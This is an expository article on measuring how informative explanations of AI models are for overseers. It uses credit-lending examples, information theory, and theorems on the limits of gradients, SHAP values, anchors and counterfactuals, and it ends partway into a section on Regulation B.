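# Accurate but uninformative explanations of AI models, and how to measure what an explanation tells an overseer

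## What it means for a true explanation to say nothing

An explanation of an AI model is any statement or display offered as an account of why the model gave an output or what happens inside it. People ask for explanations because a trained model is usually a very large set of numbers, and even its developers cannot tell by looking at them why it turned down a loan or answered a question as it did. An overseer is whoever has to act on the explanation, whether an auditor, a regulator, a safety tester, or software that monitors other software. Much of the research on explanations concerns false ones, but an overseer can also learn nothing new from a true one.

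Explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each input, such as income or age, a number for its share in the output. A counterfactual is a changed input, ideally as close as possible to the original, for which the model would have given a different output. A free-text rationale gives reasons in ordinary prose. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. A description of internal activations states in words what the numbers computed at an internal layer of a neural network represent.

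### Faithful, plausible, informative

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output or what the model represents internally. It is plausible if it seems sensible to the reader. It is informative if it tells a particular reader something about the model that they could not have derived from what they already had. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility in much the same way, and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people reach a goal such as making a better decision. Utility is close to informativeness, but a reader can learn something true and have no use for it.

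Consumer credit offers examples of explanations that have some of these properties but not others, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. In the United States, Regulation B, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender that refuses an application to give its principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

A faithful explanation can sound absurd. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives the example of "age of automobile". If the scoring system counted the car's age against the applicant, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. An unfaithful reason that sounds more plausible than this one is more worrying. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that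 a lender who did not have to be faithful could give an innocuous reason when the real ground was a protected characteristic.

An explanation that only repeats the decision is faithful but uninformative. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* rules out as "insufficient" any statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Such a statement is true of everyone the scoring system turned down, and an applicant can infer it from the refusal. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example, an "explanation" that just returns the model's output, and describes it as perfectly faithful and obviously useless.

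A plausible explanation can be uninformative. Suppose a borrower's file shows six missed payments and the lender cites them to explain its decision. Nobody would doubt the explanation, but anyone who had read the file would learn little from it. Citing the age of the borrower's car would be less plausible but more informative, because no reader would have guessed it. Readers find an explanation plausible when it fits their expectations but learn most when it doesn't, so a developer who tunes explanations to please readers has some reason to expect them to become less informative.

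Shanklin and colleagues take a faithful explanation to be one that accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and they prove that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a model refuses an application that has two defects, either of which is enough for a refusal. An explanation that names only one defect passes the first test, because that defect alone leads to a refusal, but fails the second, because the other defect still does. Shanklin and colleagues argue that how people use an attribution has to determine what it claims about the model. So when someone calls an explanation accurate, it helps to know which claim it is accurate about, and in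 comparison with what.

### One refusal, five accurate explanations

For example, a lender's model might compare each applicant with a typical approved applicant, who scores 645. The model subtracts points wherever the applicant compares badly, and the lender grants the loan if the final score is 600 or above. One applicant loses 10 points for income, 15 for late payments and 40 for postcode. That leaves a score of 580, so the lender refuses the loan.

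An auditor has the application file, the refusal and a general knowledge of lending. That is her baseline, meaning what she has without any explanation. She does not have the points. She must approve the model or suspend it, and her decision turns on whether it relies on postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity where neighbourhoods are segregated. (The ban on scoring by postcode that she enforces is part of the example. Regulation B itself has recently become narrower: as Shanklin and colleagues note, a 2026 rule removed its "effects test", which concerned practices that discriminate by their results, while leaving in place the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.)

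The lender could send her any of the following, and all of them are true.

- "The score was below the threshold." This restates the output. She already had the refusal.
- "Personal and financial factors led to the refusal." This is coarse: it groups together causes that she needs to tell apart. Income belongs under the phrase and so does postcode, and the sentence would be true whether or not the model used postcode at all.
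- "Income lowered the score." This is generic, because nearly everyone who gets a refusal earns less than the typical approved applicant. She could attach the sentence to almost any refusal by almost any lender.
- "Late payments counted against the applicant." This is predictable. The late payments are in the file and she knows that lenders penalise them, so she could have written the sentence herself.
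- "Postcode cost the applicant 40 points, and without that loss the lender would have granted the loan." With the 40 points back the score is 620, which passes. Restoring the points for late payments gives only 595, and restoring those for income gives 590.

The postcode sentence names a factor she did not know the model used, and gives her a prediction she can check by submitting the same application with a different postcode. If the prediction holds, that one case is enough to show that the model relies on postcode. A refusal in which postcode did not count against the applicant would not show that the model ignores postcode, since it might penalise other postcodes.

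Regulation B prohibits some of these failures and allows others. The threshold sentence would not comply, and "personal and financial factors" would hardly count as specific. The sentences about income and late payments name factors that the model did score, but they break the rule by omitting others, because the CFPB forbids a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The rule makes no exception for facts the applicant already knows, so if delinquent debts in the credit history led to the refusal, the lender must say so. That seems right for applicants, who may know about their debts without knowing that the debts decided the matter, but the auditor's position is different. The rule also doesn't require everything in the postcode sentence. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, so the word "postcode" alone would be enough for a notice.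 From that word alone, the auditor would learn that the model used postcode here, but not how much it mattered.

### Molière's doctor and Grice's maxim

The complaint is much older than AI. In the closing scene of Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it contains a "dormitive virtue", a power to put the senses to sleep, and the chorus applauds. Philosophers have used the phrase ever since for an answer that only restates the question in grander terms. The candidate's answer is not wrong, and it could still inform some listeners. Doctors used to give opium dissolved in alcohol, so a patient who wondered whether the alcohol caused the sleep would learn from him that the opium did. The examiners learn nothing from the answer because their question already assumed this.

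In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice treats conversation as a cooperative activity with a purpose, and holds that speakers should do more than tell the truth. His general rule, the first maxim of quantity, is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and what is required depends on the purpose of the exchange. Taken literally, "War is war" is not informative enough for any conversation. "Somewhere in the South of France" is not informative enough for a traveller planning a route to visit a friend, though it would be enough in small talk.

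Grice was mostly interested in what hearers infer from such remarks. The traveller concludes that the speaker does not know which town the friend lives in. When a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by praising his English and his regular attendance, the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Both inferences assume that the speaker is cooperating and has a reason for not saying more. An auditor might reason that way about a compliance officer who writes "personal and financial factors", but she cannot do so about attribution software, which prints the same sort of list whatever the list leaves out. A lender with something to hide is not cooperating either. It is breaking the maxim quietly, which Grice observes is liable to mislead.

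### Measuring it in bits

Information theory can put a number on "no wiser". The entropy of a question Q measures how unsure a reader is of its answer:

H(Q) = −Σ p(q) log₂ p(q)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p(q) is the probability that the reader gives to each. Two equally likely answers make one bit of entropy, and an answer that the reader already knows makes zero. The mutual information between the question and an explanation E is the average fall in entropy when the reader learns E:

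I(Q; E) = H(Q) − H(Q | E)

Conditional mutual information counts only the fall that is left for a reader who already has the baseline B:

I(Q; E | B) = H(Q | B) − H(Q | B, E)

Suppose the auditor supervises 100 lenders, 50 of which rely on postcode, and she cannot tell which from the application files. She picks a lender at random and asks for a truthful attribution for one refusal. Before it arrives, her uncertainty about whether that lender relies on postcode is one bit of entropy. Lenders that rely on postcode do not penalise every applicant for it, so suppose the attribution would show a postcode penalty at 40 of those 50. Because it is truthful, it would show none at the 50 lenders that do not rely on postcode.

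If the penalty appears, which happens 40% of the time, she knows the answer and her entropy is zero. If it does not, 60 lenders remain possible and 10 of them rely on postcode, so the chance is one in six and her entropy is 0.65 bits. Her average remaining entropy is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the attribution reduces her entropy by 0.61 bits. The files contained no information about the answer, so conditioning on them does not change this result.

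Suppose that, at both sorts of lender, half of refused applicants have late payments on file, and that every lender penalises late payments. Someone who has not seen the file and wants to know whether late payments counted against this applicant gains one bit from learning whether the lender makes the remark about late payments. The auditor has the file, so her conditional mutual information on that question is zero. Neither of them learns anything about the postcode question from the remark.

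None of these quantities depends on whether the explanation is true. If a lender wrote "thin credit file" on exactly the refusals that were due to postcode, and those applicants had full credit files, every such notice would be false. An auditor who had worked out the pattern would still learn as much from them as from honest notices. A high score in bits is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, which someone has to check separately.

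### A reader, a baseline and a question

Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends on who reads it, what they already know (the baseline), and what they want to learn about. A larger baseline often makes an explanation redundant, as the file does with late payments, but the reader may also need some background knowledge to learn anything from the explanation. For example, "reason code 14" is useless without the lender's list of codes. Günther and colleagues build this dependence into their definition, under which the same kind of explanation can fail because the reader knows too little about the model for it to rule anything out, or because the reader already knew its content.

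The formulas assume a reader who draws every consequence of the information they have. If such a reader has the model's complete code, no true account of how the model works can add a single bit, because the code already implies it. But if the code consists of thousands of decision trees, a real auditor would still find the sentence about postcode useful. What a reader "could already derive" has to mean what they could derive with the time and skill they actually have, and that is much harder to measure than entropy.

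How much an explanation tells someone also depends on the question they are asking. Grice remarks that people often give information, like money, without knowing what the recipient will want to do with it, and whoever writes explanations for a lender is usually in that position. "Income lowered the score" is nearly worthless to an auditor who is asking about postcodes, but it would answer the question of an engineer who suspects that a faulty data feed has stopped the model from reading incomes at all. The number of bits an answer provides also doesn't determine how much it matters. That depends on what the overseer would do differently on hearing it, which is measured separately as the value of information.

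## When an explanation rules out no possible model

The calculation in bits depended on the share of lenders that rely on postcode, which auditors rarely know. A cruder test needs no probabilities. The auditor lists every model that could have produced the output she saw, then checks whether the explanation rules any of them out. Günther and colleagues base their definition of an informative explanation on this idea, and prove that several of the most popular explanation methods fail the test unless the reader already knows that the model is fairly simple.

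### Sixteen possible models

Suppose a lender's model uses only two yes-or-no features of an applicant: A, whether they live in the north of the city, and B, whether they have late payments. It outputs yes to refuse the applicant and no otherwise. There are four kinds of applicant, and a model can output yes or no for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible models.

The auditor sees one case, in which an applicant from the north with late payments was refused a loan. Half of the sixteen models would have granted it, so eight remain.

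If the explanation she now receives is "the output is yes", all eight models remain possible, because she had already used that fact to get down to eight. If it is "changing feature A alone flips the output", she learns that an applicant with late payments who lived in another part of the city would have got the loan. She then knows the model's output for a second kind of applicant, which leaves four possible models.

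| Remaining model | North, late payments | Elsewhere, late payments | North, no late payments | Elsewhere, no late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if both apply | refuse | grant | grant | grant |
| Refuse everyone in the north | refuse | grant | refuse | grant |
| Refuse if both apply or neither does | refuse | grant | grant | refuse |
| Refuse all but the second group | refuse | grant | refuse | refuse |

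Two of the eight models, "refuse everyone" and "refuse anyone with late payments", don't depend on where people live. Both have been ruled out, so she now knows that the model uses location, although she can't tell which of the remaining four it is.

How much she learns from an explanation depends heavily on what she already knew. Suppose the lender had already told her, truthfully, that the model uses at most one of the two features. Only six of the sixteen models fit that description. The refusal cuts them to three (refuse everyone, refuse the north, refuse late payers), and the sentence about feature A leaves only one, so she knows the whole model. But if she had known from the start that the model used only location, she could have worked out from the refusal alone that it refuses the north and approves everyone else, and the sentence about feature A would have added nothing.

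### The general definition

Real models take incomes and ages as inputs, and nobody can write out the list. Günther and colleagues work with sets of functions instead. Let 𝓕 be all the models that the reader considers possible, which is how her background knowledge enters. Let f be the actual model, x₀ the case in question and E(f, x₀) the explanation. Then

𝓕_predict = all g in 𝓕 with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

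𝓕_explain = all g in 𝓕_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

In the small example, these sets had eight and four members. An explanation is trivial if the two sets are the same, and non-trivial if it rules out at least one model.

With infinitely many models on the list, removing one is not much of an achievement, so the definition asks for more. Draw a random sample S of other cases. The models in 𝓕_predict can produce various patterns of outputs on S, and so can the models in 𝓕_explain. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which a pattern that was possible before the explanation has become impossible:

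Pr( 𝓕_explain on S ⊊ 𝓕_predict on S ) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means "is strictly contained in". A method is fully uninformative for a class of models if this strict containment never holds, whatever the sample size. The definition is therefore about the model's behaviour on other cases. Günther and colleagues defend that choice by pointing to how people use explanations. For example, a doctor who reads how much each measurement contributed to a patient's risk score will use that information to guess how the score would change if one of the measurements changed.

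Some examples are clearly trivial. One is the tautological explanation, which returns the model's own output. Another reports the largest number on the application form, so every model would get the same explanation.

The gradient of a decision tree is a subtler case, because it rules out some models and is still uninformative. A gradient gives, for each numeric input, the rate at which the output rises as that input rises. A decision tree sends each applicant through a series of thresholds ("income above $40,000?") and gives everyone who ends up in the same place the same output. The output is flat between thresholds, so the gradient is zero for practically every applicant. A zero gradient rules out any tree with a threshold at exactly this applicant's income. But it doesn't rule out the same tree with that threshold moved slightly lower, and the two trees agree on any finite sample with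 no incomes in the gap between the thresholds.

If the reader knows that a model is linear and knows its output at one point, the gradient determines the model completely, however many inputs it has. 𝓕_explain then contains only the true model. But if the reader already knew all the slopes, the gradient would be as uninformative as the tautology.

### Results for four kinds of explanation

The main theorems cover gradients, SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals. SHAP gives each input a share of the difference between this case's score and the average score. An anchor is a rule such as "applicants with income under $30,000 and three late payments are refused", together with its precision, the share of applicants covered by the rule who get that decision. A weak counterfactual is any changed input that gets a different decision, and a strong counterfactual is the nearest such input. The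 theorems assume that inputs vary continuously.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model could be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a cap on steepness; any polynomial | a function whose slopes are bounded and change at a limited rate; a polynomial with limits on degree and coefficients |
| SHAP values | a tree of any depth; a sum of one-input trees of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
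| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth; any continuous function | a tree of limited depth; a function of limited steepness, if the reader also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth; any continuous function |

The gradient of a model's score at one applicant rules out nothing about the model's outputs for any finite sample of other applicants. To prove this, we start with any rival model that gives the first applicant the correct score, whatever it outputs elsewhere. Because none of the other applicants is identical to the first, some small ball around the first contains none of them. Inside the ball, we replace the rival with the true model, joining the two smoothly near the edge. The patched rival then has the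 correct gradient at the first applicant and keeps its own outputs for everyone else in the sample.

The patch can be tiny, because the ripple (1/k) · sin(k · s · (x − x₀)) never rises above 1/k, but its slope at x₀ is s for every k. With k = 1,000 and s = 5, a ripple a thousandth of a point high changes a slope of −3 to +2. Gradients are therefore informative for linear functions but fully uninformative for linear functions with arbitrarily small ripples. Capping the steepness doesn't help, because the slope can still change arbitrarily abruptly below the cap.

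The gradient does constrain the score away from the applicant if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, then moving a distance t from the applicant changes the score by slope × t, give or take (β/2)t². Say the score rises by 2 points per extra $1,000 of income, and this rate can change by at most 0.1 for each $1,000. Earning $10,000 more then raises the score by 20 points, give or take 5. At $40,000 more, the estimated gain and the margin of error are both 80 points, so the gradient no longer guarantees that the score goes up.

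SHAP's failure is less obvious because the method draws on the whole population. It fixes some of the applicant's inputs, fills in the rest from other applicants, and records how the average score changes when it fixes one more. Apart from the overall average, the calculation uses only the scores of real or imaginary applicants who share at least one exact input value with the original applicant. When incomes and balances run to many decimal places, a random sample contains no such people. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each sampled applicant in a small box and give them any score without changing the scores SHAP uses. It can then adjust an unused region to restore the overall average. This can fail for a large enough sample, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs and the sample can use them all, leaving nothing to adjust.

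The result for sums of one-input trees is more striking because SHAP is so accurate for these models. Each SHAP value is exactly the input's own contribution, measured from its average. But a SHAP value for income describes only one income, and the contribution of an income one cent higher could be anything.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about SHAP by a different argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They treat an attribution as evidence in a statistical test, for example of whether the output rises or falls when an input increases slightly. For any two such behaviours, they construct two models, one with each behaviour, that receive the same attribution. So for moderately rich model classes, including most neural networks, no test that uses only SHAP values can guarantee a better balance of false alarms and misses than guessing.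 The same is true of Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input.

A strong counterfactual is informative because it covers the space between the applicant and the counterfactual. If the nearest applicant with a different decision is at distance 5, then everybody closer than 5 gets the same decision, and some of the sample may fall there. A weak counterfactual gives the decision at a single point, which a random sample will miss. Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so people actually receive the weak kind. Searching for the smallest change to one input at a time doesn't solve this, because the search covers only a few lines through the space and the model's decisions off those lines could be anything.

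The same distinction applies to anchors. An anchor rule without exceptions fixes the model's decision over a whole region. But if the rule allows a few exceptions, a complex model can have them wherever the sampled applicants are.

The auditor's best explanation is "Without the postcode penalty, the lender would have granted the loan." This amounts to a weak counterfactual, in which changing only the postcode in the file changes the decision. Under these theorems, it is fully uninformative if the lender's model could be anything. It still proves that the model used postcode in this one case, but it guarantees nothing about any other applicant, not even one whose income differs by a cent. The auditor can therefore act on it if one violation is enough to suspend a model, but not if she has to show a pattern.

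### Asking for more explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations. With explanations of a thousand refusals, for example, 𝓕_predict is the set of models that match all thousand outputs, and 𝓕_explain is the set that also match all the explanations. The patchwork argument then uses a thousand small balls instead of one, each shrunk until it touches neither its neighbours nor the sample. The results do not extend to overlapping anchors, because two rules that have exceptions can combine into one that has none.

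This seems to conflict with common practice, since analysts often average SHAP values over many cases to get a picture of the whole model. The proof shows that no number of these averages lets a reader rule out a pattern of decisions with certainty if she allows for arbitrarily complicated models, though it doesn't show that the averages are wrong.

Querying the model directly can do better, on one condition. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a very simple procedure for finding out whether an output responds to a feature: try n random values of the feature and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. Suppose the feature can vary over a range δ and the output can't change faster than L per unit. Then the procedure never raises a false alarm, and it catches a real dependence with probability

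1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 queries give a 90% chance of catching it. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. For ten features and a small effect, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000. These figures depend heavily on the steepness limit L, because without it the output could spike between any two of the values tried. The limit doesn't help someone who has only SHAP values, because the impossibility result still holds for models of limited steepness.

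### Telling the reader how simple the model is

When the reader has to allow for very complicated models, one remedy is to tell her that the model is simple. For example, the lender could tell the auditor that its model is a points scorecard with a fixed penalty for each postcode. The sentence about 40 points would then apply to everyone in that postcode, and the auditor could work out which other refused applicants would have been approved without the penalty. The explanation is the same, but the auditor has far fewer possible models to consider. This works only if the model is in fact simple and the auditor knows that it is.

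A lender that can't promise its model is simple everywhere may still be able to promise that it is simple near the input being explained. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative for any model with bounded, continuous gradients if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient varies within that radius. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this result into a practical proposal for explanation cards, short texts that give the explanation and say how far it holds.

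In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her that she would get it if she had $14,000. She works out that she can save $5,000 a year if her income rises to $55,000, and plans to reapply in two years. By then she will be 34 and have a different income, but the bank's statement was about a 32-year-old earning $50,000. The counterfactual was correct, but if the bank's model is complicated, it doesn't guarantee that she will get the loan when she reapplies, and she can't know whether the model is complicated.

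One sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. It says this will work as long as savings stay above that amount and the applicant doesn't open a current account. It also says that housing and other loans make no difference, but that a change of job or in the number of dependants might matter. The paper proves that a counterfactual passes the test of informativeness if it includes such a region of stability, around either the applicant or the suggested change, and fails if it includes neither. Knowing only that higher savings would also be accepted isn't enough to pass.

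The cards move work from the reader to the lender, who has the model and can compute the region, but they depend on the lender to compute it honestly. The paper suggests that the cards could help companies meet the transparency duties in Articles 13 and 86 of the European Union's AI Act, but it reports no user tests of whether people understand them better than bare explanations.

### Certainty and probability

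Under the definition, an explanation is informative only if it makes some pattern of decisions impossible. A reader can learn much more from an explanation by also counting the patterns it makes very unlikely.

The gap is widest for anchors. Suppose a rule covers a group of applicants, 95% of whom are refused, and the auditor draws ten people from the group at random. If the lender fixed its model before she drew them, the chance that all ten are exceptions is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Under the theorem, the rule is still uninformative, because there is some model with 95% precision whose exceptions are exactly those ten people. That possibility would matter if the lender could foresee her sample and adjust the model to suit it, but the theorem's standard seems much too strict for an ordinary spot check.

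Other researchers use probabilistic explanations, partly because explanations that guarantee the decision are often too long to use. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a model that will probably make the same decision for applicants with the same income, whatever their age. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes the approach as increasingly prominent and anchors as a related heuristic. Günther and colleagues would like to extend their framework in this direction, so that a reader who has seen many explanations could, with high probability, rule out models, but they leave this for future work. An anchor's precision supplies the probability, but a gradient comes with no such figure, so a probabilistic account of gradients would have to assume something about the models that lenders tend to train.

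Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then tested whether attributions could predict whether a slight change to one feature would raise or lower the output, and whether it would affect the output much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs nearby) sometimes did much better than chance. On images, all the methods were near chance.

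For gradients, the worst case in the theorems is not the usual case, at least for small networks on tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that these networks had learned quite simple functions, which would fit the theorems, since gradients work when the model is simple. But they also found tabular tasks on which gradients did no better than chance, and they see no way to tell in advance which kind of task one has without strong knowledge of the model. Considering the average case instead of the worst case helps SHAP less. When Bilodeau and colleagues averaged over a toy family of one-input curves, the sign of the SHAP attribution still gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

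### Passing the test

Because the test is yes-or-no, an explanation that barely passes still counts as informative. For example, a counterfactual that holds only within a few cents of the suggested balance passes, because that region still has some probability. The paper on explanation cards concedes that most people would call such an explanation useless, which is one reason its cards state the size of the region.

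*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, the first version of the framework, used a graded measure. It compared the two sets of models by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best-fitting model in a set can match random labels. In the sixteen-model example, a coin toss labels each of the four kinds of applicant "refuse" or "grant", and a model's score is the average of +1 for each label it matches and −1 for each it misses. Some model among the sixteen matches any labels, so the set scores 1. After the refusal, one of the four outputs is fixed and matches only half the time, so the expected score falls to 0.75. After the sentence about feature A, two outputs are fixed and the expected score is 0.5.

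Under the first version's definition, an explanation was informative if the score fell by any amount. The revised version replaces this with the definition in terms of patterns. More explanations meet this definition, so failing to meet it is more significant. The revised theorems also don't fully support the old title, because strong counterfactuals and anchors without exceptions are informative about trees of any depth.

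Neither version identifies what the reader has learned. The sentence about feature A halved the list of possible models, but the auditor cared about which half it ruled out. Günther and colleagues say that their concept doesn't specify what the information consists of or how anyone could extract it, and they call informativeness a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good explanation. "Necessary" seems right for a reader who wants guarantees about other cases, but too strong for one who needs a single proven violation. Other measures test whether people predict the model better with the explanation (its simulatability gain) and whether it improves their decisions (its value of information).

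The theorems also cover only tabular data and explanations of single outputs, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work. The proofs for SHAP and weak counterfactuals rely on inputs so finely graded that no two applicants share a value. Thousands of people share a postcode, so a model that used only postcodes and a few income bands would be closer to the sixteen-model example, where a single flipped output did restrict the possibilities. Within their scope, the results are hard to avoid. They already assume that explanations are computed exactly and supplied in good faith, and better wording or a clearer chart can't add information that the explanation never contained.

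Many engineers would say that SHAP helps them debug models, and Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can be useful heuristics for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. They direct their criticism at high-risk uses, in which people expect to be able to rely on the explanation. The distinction is reasonable, partly because an engineer can check an explanation more easily than an applicant can. An engineer who suspects from a SHAP plot that a model relies on a faulty column can alter the column and rerun the model the same afternoon. The applicant who was told to save another $10,000 won't know for two years whether the explanation was right.

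## Explanations that are too coarse

An explanation that puts distinct causes under one label can rule out many models and still leave the auditor unable to distinguish the two she cares about. "Personal and financial factors" is an obvious example, but labels that sound more precise can have the same problem. A lender that gives "residential history" as the reason for a refusal may mean that the applicant moved too recently or lives in the wrong postcode.

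A label in an explanation is too coarse for a particular overseer if it covers causes that she would act on differently. Every explanation groups different cases under one label, so a lack of detail alone doesn't make a label too coarse. For example, "late payments" covers both a payment that came a day late and one that came a year late, which is a problem only if the overseer would treat the two differently.

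### Which causes share a label

Suppose each refusal has exactly one decisive cause, a factor without which the lender would have granted the loan. From past audits of many lenders, the auditor knows how often each cause is decisive: income in 40% of refusals, late payments in 30%, length of residence in 20% and postcode in 10%. She now reviews one refusal from a lender she has not examined before. If postcode was the decisive cause, she will suspend the model. The table compares three sets of labels that the lender might use.

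| Labels the lender uses | Bits about the cause | Bits about whether it was postcode |
|---|---|---|
| A separate label for each of the four causes | 1.85 | 0.47 |
| "Postcode" or "something else" | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| "Finances" or "residential history" | 0.88 | 0.19 |

Merging income, late payments and length of residence into "something else" removes nothing she needs, since none of them would make her suspend the model. The labels in the last row carry nearly twice as much information about the cause as those in the row above, but less than half as much about her question. If the notice gives "residential history" as the reason, there is a one-in-three chance that postcode was decisive. She may not be able to find out from more of the same lender's notices either, because a lender that scores only length of residence could honestly send the same ones.

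Grouping causes together does no harm to a decision if, for every group, one action is best whichever cause in the group was at work. Splitting these groups further would not change what the reader does. It would not hurt her either if using the detail took no extra effort, a point that the statistician David Blackwell made precise in comparing signals.

Whether a label is too coarse depends on what the reader would do with it. "Finances" covers both income and late payments. That is fine for the auditor, who would do nothing about either, but too coarse for an applicant, who would look for a better-paid job if the problem were her income and pay off her arrears if it were late payments.

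Summing attributions by category makes a chart easier to read, but it can do more damage than a vague word because positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose a scorecard subtracts 40 points for an applicant's postcode and adds 35 for her ten years at the same address. "Residential history: −5" is correct, but it ranks below a loss of 10 points for income, so an auditor who looks only at the largest penalties will miss the 40-point penalty for her postcode.

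### When there is too much detail

The lender might instead hand over its entire scoring formula. This rules out every model but the true one, and it includes the postcode penalty. But suppose the formula has 400 terms, one of which is 0.8 × R17, where R17 is an index of local repayment rates that the software looks up by postcode in a separate file. An auditor who searches the formula for "postcode" finds nothing, so she can miss the penalty even though the formula preserves every distinction she needs.

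Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose criteria for explanations of neural networks that separate these two faults. Their "precision" is the average log-probability of the data if the explanation is true. It is high when the explanation makes definite predictions that exclude other possibilities. For predicting whether a different postcode would have reversed the refusal, "residential history" has a precision of −0.92 bits, because it leaves the probability at one in three. The sentence about the 40 points and the full formula both score 0, the maximum.

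The last two explanations differ in conciseness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure as the number of bits it takes to write an explanation down, given what the reader already knows. The postcode sentence is much more concise. But length is only a rough guide to how difficult an explanation is for the auditor. She still couldn't understand a short formula with R17 in it, but she might understand a long one with a clearly labelled table of postcode penalties.

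### Sophie the pigeon

Philosophers call the right level of detail in a causal claim "proportionality", an idea that Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. James Woodward retells the standard example in *Proportionality* (2021). Trainers have taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks at it. The question is whether she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet.

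Scarlet is a shade of red, so both words describe the target correctly. Yablo thinks the target's being red caused the peck, not its being scarlet. A milder complaint is that "scarlet" is too specific, because it leaves out the fact that Sophie would have pecked at other reds.

A cause is proportional to its effect when changes in one correspond to changes in the other. Sophie stops pecking if the target stops being red, but she may not stop if it only stops being scarlet, because it could now be crimson, which is also red. Another pigeon in the literature, Alice, pecks only at scarlet. "Red" is too coarse to explain her pecking because it includes crimson targets, which she would ignore.

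Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of the applicant's postcode, which is south of the river. If the model penalises every postcode south of the river, naming only the applicant's is true but too specific, because the auditor can't tell whether she has found a general policy or an error in one row of a table. If the model penalises only that postcode, "south of the river" is too coarse. The auditor can't tell from one refusal which description is at the right level of detail, so she has to vary the postcode and see how the model's decision changes.

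Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that this sort of criterion fails to select the intended level of explanation. Her target is Woodward's interventionist account, on which an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. The criterion may allow explanations that are too specific. If the only alternative to scarlet is a particular shade of blue, the exact shade predicts Sophie's pecking perfectly, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet". It may also recommend explanations so general that they are almost empty. Across every possible circumstance, the description that best predicts her pecking is that something happened of the kind that makes her peck.

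The lending example shows this overshoot. The lender refuses a loan whenever the score is below the threshold and grants it otherwise, so "The score was below the threshold" matches refusal perfectly. Judged by proportionality alone, that explanation would be hard to improve on, even though it is the least informative of the five.

A defender of the interventionist account can reply that an explanation should identify changes that would have produced a different outcome, and that the empty description identifies none. Nobody can raise a score except by changing something that feeds into it, whereas the auditor can directly change the postcode in a test application. The reply seems right to me about what explanations are for, but it means that the best level of explanation depends on what the reader can change.

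In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) also reformulates proportionality to meet his critics. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, he describes it as the extent to which a claim represents the full range of dependencies relevant to the effect. On this version, a coarse description is acceptable if it omits none of those dependencies, but a finer one need not be worse. A complete physical description of Sophie might therefore seem best of all, but Woodward replies that nobody ever has one.

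This answer doesn't carry over to AI models, because a lender has the complete description of its model and can print it. The drawback of giving the auditor the printout is the time she would need to read it, and a standard based only on dependencies doesn't include that time.

People also tolerate more loss of information than Woodward's account recommends. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo point out that people discard some causal information when they compress it, and that this fits poorly with an account that treats human practice as evidence. One possibility they suggest is that such explanations give up some proportionality in exchange for another merit. An auditor would often accept that exchange. If the model penalises all but two of the postcodes south of the river, the explanation "the model penalises postcodes south of the river" loses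 a little information, but she would still suspend the model.

### Regulation B and the factors a lender scores

American credit law bases the required level of detail on the lender's own system. Regulation B rejects explanations that cite only the qualifying score or the lender's "internal standards or policies". The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which supplies sample notices, addresses labels that sound specific enough but are still too broad.

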